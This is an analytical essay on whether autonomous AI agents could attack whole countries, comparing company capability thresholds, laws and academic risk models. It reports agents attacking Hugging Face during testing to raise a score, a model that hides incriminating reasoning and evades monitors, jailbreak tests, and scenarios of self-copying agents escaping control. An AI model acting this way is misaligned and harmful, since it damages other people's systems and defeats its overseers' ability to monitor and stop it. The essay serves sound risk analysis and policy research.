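# Could autonomous AI agents attack whole countries? The evidence on feasibility, capability thresholds and mass casualties

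## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human direction. A model works as an agent when it is given a command line and told to find a way into a test network, but not when it just explains to a user what a firewall does. By 2026 criminals and governments were using agents to break into real computer systems, and some agents had broken into systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Some heads of AI companies think that swarms, or large groups of agents working together, could soon do damage on the scale of a country or the whole internet, but a number of security specialists doubt it. This disagreement often obscures a separate question, which is whether an attack on that scale would kill many people or mainly cause them to lose money and time.

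### The warnings

The best-known warning came on 12 September 2026 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). He put the potential damage at "hundreds of billions of dollars".

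News reports left out some of the conditions in Amodei's claim. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei was describing a hypothetical swarm, more capable than the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test earlier that year, but with "a similar level of misalignment". (Misalignment is the gap between what developers want from a model and what the model actually pursues.) If developers narrow that gap, or if capabilities grow more slowly than Amodei expects, his warning would no longer apply. He also claims only that such a swarm would be able to do this, not that one will. The period runs from March to September 2027, so events in 2026 could not have proved the claim wrong.

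Amodei does not forecast deaths in the passage, but he leaves the possibility open. He measures the harm in dollars and mentions injury only to note that "no one was hurt" in the Hugging Face incident. However, he says a stronger swarm could have done "catastrophic" damage, and he expects the scale of damage to keep rising if models become more powerful without better safeguards.

Amodei was more explicit in January 2026, when he explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* why he had dwelt on biological weapons and given hacking only a paragraph. He wrote that cyberattacks were "much less likely to kill people" and would not kill on anything like the scale of a biological attack. He also saw some hope that cyber defence could keep up. He still expected AI-led attacks to become an unprecedented threat to computer systems around the world. In June, after Anthropic had seen what its model Claude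 Mythos Preview could do, he listed the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security as exposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and described the danger as "disruption". The June essay also compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people when companies design or operate them badly, but that comparison covers AI as a whole, including biological weapons and loss of control.

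Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has spoken less precisely. In April 2026 Axios (2026) reported that senior people in technology, business and government feared that new models could enable what Axios called a "world-shaking cyberattack" within the year. "I think that's totally possible," Altman said. In the video of the conversation, Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, he added that avoiding one would take a "tremendous amount of work", much of it outside the AI laboratories, by security companies, the major platforms, governments and those who maintain open-source software. Neither Altman nor the interviewer, Mike Allen, said what would make an attack world-shaking, and neither mentioned deaths from one.

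Altman's tone in September was similar. He told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" but also that he didn't "want to go too doomer here". Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman agreed in public that the industry needed to pace itself. His post, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026), supports the slowdown but doesn't mention a botnet, so it doesn't show that he shares Amodei's forecast.

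Both men sell the technology they are warning about. Axios conceded in April that Altman "has every reason to hype the technology" to raise money at higher valuations, and disclosed its own licensing agreement with OpenAI. But both men see models before the public does, and most outsiders can only "take our word for it", as Altman asked in September.

A milder warning has much wider support. In August 2026 OpenAI and more than 100 other companies published an open letter predicting that within months AI-enabled attacks would become more advanced and harder to defend against (Cirrone, 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*). The companies behind it included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). In November VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain — AI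 2027* that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics now agreed that cyber disruptions would become "a way of life". Frequent disruption is much less severe than a captured internet, and agreement that it is coming is little evidence about mass death.

### What an attacker could take over

Amodei gave few specifics, and Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally. Existing botnets are a reasonable place to start, and a Chinese explainer, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), describes how they work. One hijacked security camera can do little harm, but several hundred thousand devices sending traffic to the same target can fill its connection or exhaust its servers, so that users can't load the site. Controllers also use botnets to send spam and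 steal information, or rent them out to other criminals.

Botnets grew large long before AI agents existed. Mirai, a piece of malicious software from 2016, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it had acted with German and Canadian police against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. Their operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. Three million is still a tiny share of the billions of devices online. An agent can adapt to what it finds, while older malicious software mostly follows a fixed program. A botnet run by agents might therefore do more with each device, but that doesn't show it could spread across the whole internet.

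Hijacking a device is one kind of intrusion, which means any unauthorised access to a computer or network, whatever the intruder does afterwards. Security analysts divide a full operation into broad stages: reconnaissance, first entry, gaining wider privileges, moving through the network, keeping access, and acting on the objective, which may be theft, extortion or disruption. In a sustained operation, the intruder keeps access and pursues the objective for weeks or months while defenders respond. An agent may be very good at getting in but poor at staying unnoticed, so a test score for getting in does not show how well it can stay unnoticed.

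The kind of system an intruder reaches matters as much as how long the access lasts. Information technology (IT) stores and moves data, such as email, payroll, bank records and websites. Operational technology (OT) is the computers that run physical equipment, such as power stations, water works and factories. The two are often connected, but breaking into a water company's billing system does not by itself give an intruder control of its pumps. OT varies a lot from site to site and often sits behind separate barriers, and many plants have mechanical safety devices and staff who can run the equipment by hand. So an attacker who controls a great many ordinary computers through a botnet does not necessarily control any machinery.

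IT failures can hurt people even when no one has tampered with an industrial controller. A hospital that loses its patient records or laboratory system may have to delay treatment or send ambulances elsewhere. Any resulting deaths would be scattered and hard to attribute, and their number would depend on how well staff coped.

### Who might attack

States have the most skill and money, and their operators can take their time. Amodei noted that state-sponsored groups had already used AI-led attacks for espionage by January 2026. But switching off a country's power grid is a different decision from spying on it, because a shutdown invites retaliation. Criminals mostly want money. Agents let them attack more victims at once, which makes extortion more profitable but gives them no particular reason to kill anyone.

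Lone individuals have usually lacked the ability, so the important measure for them is uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI help than without it. In the January essay, Amodei considered the argument that the people who most want to kill at random rarely have the patience for a project lasting months, so few people have both the motive and the ability. He called this "very flimsy protection". He was discussing biological weapons, but said that much of the discussion also applied to cyberattacks.

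An AI company can monitor the people who use its service and cut them off, but it has no such control over an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has described attackers who switched to open models after encountering Claude's safeguards.

Amodei's September warning is instead about agents that attack without instruction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former Trump administration official, published a memo that month on what he called "userless agents". Axios quotes his prediction that the files of such agents will not sit in any one place where a human could shut them down, and that the agents will have no human "owner". OpenAI's policy blueprint from April discusses dangerous systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act autonomously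 and can copy themselves. Threats of arrest or retaliation, which restrain states and some criminals, would have no obvious target if the attacker were such an agent. The agent also need not aim to hurt anybody. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a better test score, and a stronger swarm might likewise do damage as a by-product of a goal unrelated to killing people. That makes agents seizing computers easier to imagine than agents trying to poison a water supply.

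### Four outcomes that debate runs together

Headlines about AI and hacking can refer to any of four outcomes. The first is an intrusion into one organisation. The second is simultaneous intrusions into hundreds or thousands of organisations, or into millions of devices. The third is a country-wide attack, which disrupts essential services such as electricity, payments or hospitals throughout a country at the same time. The fourth is a mass-casualty event, which kills dozens of people or more, though laws and company policies set different thresholds.

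These are only loosely related, so an attacker who achieves the second is not necessarily close to the fourth. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices without interrupting national electricity or water supplies. An attacker might also disrupt a whole country through very few intrusions if they hit the right targets. One security executive told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global impact. Losing card payments for a day could be very expensive for a country but cause no deaths. An explosion at one chemical plant could kill dozens without disrupting the rest of the country.

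Amodei's botnet would count as many intrusions at once, and his damage estimate also implies serious disruption. Altman's "totally possible" could apply to the second, third or fourth outcome.

### What mass casualties on a national scale would require

AI agents could kill large numbers of people across a country by attacking its computers only if five conditions all held. The agents need access to critical systems. They need breadth, meaning that they reach many such systems at about the same time. (An attack on a single chemical plant could kill many people without breadth, but it would not be an attack on a country.) They need persistence, meaning that they keep their access while defenders try to find and remove them. The attack must have a physical effect, either by changing what machinery does or by stopping services that keep people alive. Finally, recovery must fail. If engineers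 restore the power before hospital generators run out of fuel, for example, the attack may cause few or no deaths.

The chance that all five conditions hold cannot be greater than the chance of the least likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition had an even chance once the ones before it were met. The chance of all five would then be one in 32, or about 3%. Even if access were certain, the chance would rise only to one in 16. Strong evidence of break-ins can therefore be consistent with real doubt about mass casualties.

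It would also be a mistake to estimate the five probabilities separately and multiply them as if they were independent. Agents skilled enough to keep control of thousands of networks against defenders would probably also be better than today's agents at handling unfamiliar industrial equipment. An attack on many regions at once would also make recovery harder, because the affected regions could not lend one another repair crews. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly at all kinds of tasks should therefore expect several of the conditions to become more likely at once.

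Researchers test parts of this chain in several ways. The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can safely run a whole multi-step attack. Some tests use an agentic offensive framework, which is software that directs AI agents in hacking tasks. Developers often first built these frameworks for authorised security testing. Other evidence comes from recorded attacks, accidents during testing, and decades of cyberattacks by people.

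| Condition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Access | Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges, uplift studies, comparisons with human experts, recorded attacks |
| Breadth | The number of victims in recorded campaigns, incidents involving many agents, the history of botnets |
| Persistence | Cyber ranges with active defenders, tests on live networks, how long recorded operations lasted |
| Physical effect | Tests on simulated OT, past cyberattacks that damaged equipment or interrupted medical care |
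| Failure of recovery | How quickly operators restored service after past attacks and outages, official assessments of national resilience |

Laboratory tests can supply a lot of evidence about access because they are easy to repeat and have clear scores. No one can run a trial in which a country loses its electricity, so evidence about recovery has to come from history and the judgement of people who run the systems. Agents capable of attacks on this scale are too new to have much history.

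Risk models, expert forecasts and official threat assessments are attempts to judge the chain as a whole. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a written description of an ability that triggers stronger safeguards or legal duties once a model has it. Companies and legislators write thresholds in advance, so a threshold is not evidence that any model has the ability, but its wording shows which of the four outcomes its writers had in mind.

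## Capability thresholds in company policies and laws

AI companies publish their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which explain how firms "intend to manage severe or extreme risks", according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted nine published frameworks with capability thresholds, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks were voluntary at first. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. The companies' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, whereas the California and New York laws specify a number of deaths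 or an amount of financial loss.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits how many attacks people can carry out. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences), or by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an intruder in. OpenAI's main worry at this level is that attackers could do far more of what they already do.

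The Critical threshold requires more skill and less human help. A model qualifies if, with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and develop working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI considers new methods the most serious threat because defenders can't predict them.

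Under its own framework, OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, the same requirement applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The botnet in Amodei's warning would qualify on economic damage alone. OpenAI says much more about deaths when it describes biological risk, where it warns that a Critical model could contribute to "millions of deaths". It says a Critical cyber model could lead to a "catastrophe" if someone used it to hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure,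 but it gives no number of deaths. OpenAI tracks a capability this closely only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, so it evidently thinks cyberattacks could do damage on that scale, though the damage it has in mind could be economic rather than thousands of deaths.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European Union

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 edition of its framework, a model reached the cyber level if it helped attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. This was a threshold for uplift, so a model could reach it even if a person directed the whole attack, and the definition did not specify how well defended the target must be. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The current edition, Google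 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in some risk areas.

Anthropic's main policy, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no cyber threshold. It covers four abilities or uses: helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, helping well-funded teams make new ones, sabotage by misaligned models in sensitive positions, and the automation of research. It discusses hacking mainly as a danger to Anthropic, which has to stop attackers from stealing its models. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no figures and says it is not adopting any legal definition. An attack that cut off one country's electricity for a week might not meet that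 description.

The omission is only partial. Anthropic says it assesses cyber offence and sorts models into tiers under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it published to meet California's law.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists cyber offence among four kinds of systemic risk that they must always assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, describes the risk as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. A model could do this without acting autonomously, either by making it much easier for newcomers to attack or by increasing the damage that attacks do. The Code leaves each company to define its own risk tiers, and METR's template says a company should always have at least one tier beyond what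 its models can currently do.

OpenAI addresses both the Code and California's law in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three cyber tiers. The second covers models that remove bottlenecks for small organisations, and the third repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. A model that meets the definition of Critical therefore also reaches the top tier, and the framework has no higher tier for more dangerous models.

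### Deaths and dollars in the law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law also specifies what the model must have done, and a cyberattack counts if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely directed the model might therefore fall outside that part of the definition, however many people died.

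The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so California's lower figure of 50 victims is probably a better guide to the amended act.

These legal thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of victims, while California's definition of catastrophic harm starts at 51, and OpenAI's financial threshold is hundreds of times higher. An attack that cost factory owners $2 billion in lost property but hurt nobody would be catastrophic under California's definition but not severe under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. An explosion that killed 30 people and injured few others would meet neither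 definition, although most people would consider it a mass-casualty event. Financial damage alone can meet any of these definitions, so a warning of "catastrophic" cyber risk is not necessarily a warning about deaths.

| Definition | Autonomy | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | A greater volume of existing attacks |
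| OpenAI, Critical | Works without human intervention, or from a general goal | Hardened, including many critical systems | Possible "catastrophe"; no number of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level (2025 wording) | Not required | No standard of defence | Added expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | Existential or globally destabilising harm |
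| EU Code, cyber offence | Not required | Includes critical systems | Large-scale attacks; no figure |
| California, SB 53 | No meaningful human oversight, for cyberattacks | Any | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |

### Models that reached the thresholds

OpenAI's models moved from High to Critical within about seven months. In December 2025, the company began planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It cited its models' steep improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and their ability to work alone for longer. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. OpenAI sometimes applies a level because it can't rule it out, even without direct evidence that the model has reached it, so a High rating may be partly a precaution.

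On 7 August 2026, OpenAI likewise announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. By 1 September, it had stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's main evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that material from the benchmark had leaked into the model's training. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into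 working attacks.

That is strong evidence of skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and anyone who could break into a popular browser or operating system would have a way into many computers. But two kinds of software are a small sample of "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's announcement mentions no test on OT, and its examples don't include planning and running a whole attack from a general goal. The definition requires only one of the two abilities, so OpenAI could reach its conclusion without that evidence. The "Critical" rating therefore doesn't mean Astra has shown it could shut down a power grid.

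OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. It judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which is the condition its framework sets for release. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

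Since Astra's abilities qualify as Critical, its safety depends heavily on those safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems also watch for misuse, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse doesn't measure how many attackers would succeed. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a setback in monitoring, because Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break security rules.

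Google DeepMind said in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning mark for the company's cyber capability level but not the level itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber level.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic nevertheless imposed a tighter restriction than OpenAI did. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair the flaws before attackers had a model as good.

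No cyber threshold required this decision. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February and has not logged adding or removing a cyber threshold since, so the version in force in April had none either. The company based the decision on its own judgement of what would happen if anyone could use the model.

*When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026), a legal commentary from Data Protection Report, noted that Mythos raised false alarms, that it found flaws under test conditions that may not match real ones, and that some of those flaws may have been of little use to an attacker. The commentary still called Mythos and similar models an "inflection point", because attacking abilities were improving faster than the defences and rules meant to contain them.

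The two releases suggest that a formal threshold is a poor guide to how widely a company will share a model. OpenAI had a threshold, declared that Astra met it and released the model broadly with safeguards. Anthropic had none and kept Mythos from the public. Discretion let Anthropic act quickly on a danger that its policy didn't cover, but the company could also have released Mythos without breaking any cyber threshold in that policy.

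### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold can be useful because a company can test for it before anyone gets hurt. Nobody can test in advance whether a model will kill 50 people, so developers measure its abilities as a proxy for harm. Those abilities cover only part of the chain of events that leads from a break-in to deaths across a country.

The Critical threshold mostly concerns access. The word "many" also implies some breadth, since a model that can break into many kinds of system could presumably reach many organisations. Persistence gets less attention. The *Preparedness Framework* lists the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction as a separate subject that OpenAI is still researching. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "sustained end-to-end operations", but only as an example of what a top-tier model might do. Neither document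 covers whether the model can make machinery behave dangerously, or how quickly a country could restore its services.

A model could thus meet the Critical threshold and still be unable to cause a mass-casualty event. A model that falls short of Critical might still contribute to many deaths if a skilled group used it against a badly defended chemical plant, because the threshold concerns hardened targets and many of the places where an attack could kill people are not well hardened.

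We can also infer little about people's exposure to harm from a model's capability alone. OpenAI measures what a model can do, then separately considers how likely harm is with its safeguards in place. An open-weight model below OpenAI's Critical threshold might be more dangerous in practice than a closely monitored model above it.

The legal definitions have the opposite weakness, because they describe what society wants to avoid without specifying which test result should stop a release. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but that means relying on the companies' own thresholds. Proving that a model "materially contributed" to deaths could also be difficult. If an attack disabled hospital records across a region, patients might die over several weeks in dozens of places, and lawyers could argue about which deaths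 the attack caused and whether those deaths counted as a single incident.

### Criticism and the developers' replies

Critics say the wording is too loose. OpenAI's definitions don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defence must be to count as "hardened". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "measurable thresholds", but the cyber tiers contain no numbers. In April 2025 the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible but expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". It also objected that OpenAI mostly didn't say how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

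METR gives a more precisely worded example, a tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own at no more than the cost of human experts. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Two laboratories testing the same model could expect roughly the same result. But a model might pass this test and still fail against a live network with people defending it.

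Anthropic has defended looser wording on similar grounds. When it revised its policy in 2024, it argued that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious. It now prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

That matters more because each company mostly judges its own work. At OpenAI, an internal group advises, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on each risk report. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the April edition an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". However, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations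 test Astra, and Anthropic has rules for external review of some of its risk reports. Anthropic also says that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough. Until governments give third parties that power, the decision stays with the companies, which lose money when they delay a release.

The companies also revise their policies often. Google DeepMind has published four editions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked the revision to both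 Astra and the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not redefine Critical to exempt Astra, although the timing looks bad. Two weeks later, it applied the existing definition and found that Astra met it. The company also accepted research delays and the extra computing power needed for monitoring, equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored. It said the revised framework would unify its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, which shows why a company needs safeguards before release as well as after it.

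The complaint is stronger against Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic had promised in the original version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

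Anthropic replies that a promise to pause could backfire. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it would lose its influence, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors or if all of them have strong protections, and it says it remains free to pause at other times. The argument is reasonable if competitors would carry on. But the promise is weakest in a close race with careless rivals, when a company has the strongest commercial reason not to stop.

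## Arguments and risk models for and against country-wide attacks

The argument that AI agents could attack a whole country starts from a shortage of skilled hackers. Few people can break into a well-defended network, stay there for months and do damage at a chosen moment, and even large governments have a limited number of them. If agents could do the same work, an attacker could have as much skilled labour as it could buy computing power for. Sceptics reply that attackers face other limits too, including physical and political constraints and the difficulty of working inside systems that belong to somebody else.

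### Agents as a substitute for skilled hackers

The most detailed version of this case comes from Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They use the title's term for AI systems that could plan and run a whole hacking campaign, without meaningful human direction, at the level of today's top criminal groups or state-backed teams. Such an agent must at least match about ten experienced hackers working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. *When AI Runs the Operations*, their Just Security article about the report, sets a higher minimum of tens of hackers and at least a million dollars. Both versions require persistence as well as access, while OpenAI's Critical threshold barely mentions persistence.

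They think such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. The report's rough guess is 2028 to 2030, which assumes that AI's ability on software tasks keeps doubling every seven months, that its cyber ability keeps doubling every eight, and that test tasks resemble real campaigns. The agents may arrive sooner, because the guess predates OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, and Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026.

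The best evidence that labour limits cyberattacks comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that Russian hacking became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, after operators had used up what they had prepared, according to Just Security. Human teams have struggled to attack many targets at once because every well-defended network needs separate work. Agents would ease that constraint because an attacker could set them to work on every bank or energy company in a country at the same time, and they could adapt to each network without waiting for a human expert.

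Governments routinely hack to spy but rarely to destroy, partly because an attack forfeits access that took months or years to gain. If AI agents could regain that access cheaply, governments would have less reason to preserve it. Ee's team therefore expects destructive operations to become much more practical. It expects little change in the use of hacking to threaten or deter other states, because demonstrating a capability to a rival reveals which weaknesses the rival needs to fix.

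The report ranks the possible damage by how difficult it would be to cause. Erasing data at many organisations at once would be easiest. Crippling a whole sector, such as finance or healthcare, would take longer to prepare. Interrupting physical services like power and transport would be harder still, and permanently destroying equipment, or using it to kill people, would be hardest.

An attacker could hurt a whole country without reaching the top of this ranking. Lloyd's, the insurance market, has estimated that a major attack on a payments system could cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years. Restoring industrial systems can take weeks, because specialists often have to reprogram them one at a time. Deaths are much less certain. Many plants have pressure-relief valves and other mechanical devices that software can't override, so even a very capable attacker may be unable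 to cause an explosion. Ships and aircraft are harder to protect this way, because a ship that stops working may drift into something.

Ee and colleagues also warn of two unlikely events that could be far worse. One is accidental escalation to nuclear war, because agents would make it easier for states to hack each other's military systems. An operation that strayed into nuclear control systems, or seemed to, could cause a crisis before either government could explain itself. The other is a lasting loss of control, in which agents drift from their instructions or an enemy subverts them, and nobody can switch them off. Ee and colleagues don't expect this of early agents, which would have to keep themselves running while many parties tried to stop them. Nuclear escalation could kill by far the most people, but it depends at least as much on how leaders respond in a crisis as on what the agents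 can do.

### Military agents that escape control

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry mainly about loss of control. They borrow a demanding definition of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale even though it killed more than 200,000 people.

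They go through a standard seven-stage description of a cyberattack and find AI tools that can handle every stage on their own, or nearly so, except the last, in which the attacker decides how to use its access and acts. They concede that no reliable autonomous planner existed for that stage and that nobody had shown the tools working together as one system. But they regard filling these gaps as an engineering job, and a much easier one than building a superintelligence.

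The next step in the argument is that states would design such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of mass civilian deaths gives a government leverage. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Rivalry would tempt governments to deploy agents before testing them properly. An agent that then escaped control would be harder to stop than a runaway drone, which runs out of fuel. The agent could copy itself, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy.

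Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that agents are too brittle to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks follow strict, well-documented rules, which makes them much easier for agents to interpret than a battlefield. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though they couldn't adapt. They also argue that copies of a large AI model could go unnoticed despite their size, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being caught in time. They doubt that a treaty would help, because inspectors would struggle to verify it and leaked code, unlike uranium, spreads easily.

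The reply about brittleness is weaker than it seems. WannaCry and NotPetya show that an attack can spread widely without any intelligence, but most of the harm was financial, and neither attack required knowledge of how a turbine or a chemical reactor works. Network protocols specify how to send a command, but not necessarily what the command will do to the machinery. The feasibility argument has a similar gap, because tools that each work in a demonstration may fail when used in sequence inside a defended network.

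The two groups also disagree about motive. If Ee's team is right that hacking is a poor way to threaten anyone, states have less reason to build the infrastructure weapons that Dubber and Lazar fear. A dead hand deters only rivals who know about it and believe it works, and proving that it works could help them disable it. A government might still build one, so this argument makes the scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out.

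### Older reasons for doubt

Scholars of cyber conflict explained why destructive attacks are rare long before AI agents could carry out any. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), Thomas Rid started from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that an act of war is violent, is a means to an end and has a political purpose. Rid argued that no cyberattack on record had met all three criteria, so hacking was better understood as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

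Much of Rid's argument is about the word "war", and he would call an attack sabotage even if it cut off a country's electricity. His more useful point is that code hurts people only indirectly. A bomb carries its own energy, but a hacker depends on energy or poison that is already in somebody's machinery, or on patients who already rely on a working computer. Cheap AI labour doesn't remove that limit, because even a million agents can't make a water pump more dangerous than its design allows.

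*The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) argues that a state gains little by switching off a rival's power unless its armed forces are ready to exploit the blackout, because the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary. AI agents weaken this argument a little, because they could give an attacker enough labour to strike again each time engineers restored a service. But repeated attacks would invite the retaliation that states want to avoid, and defenders could use agents to speed up repairs. The argument doesn't cover people who want destruction for its own sake, or agents pursuing a goal that nobody gave them. Such attackers have so far lacked the necessary skill, which AI might supply.

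Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, showed how hard it is for weak attackers to cripple strong states, although many people took it as proof that they now could. The operation took years of work, detailed intelligence and tests on real equipment, which few states could manage, and it set back Iran's programme only modestly.

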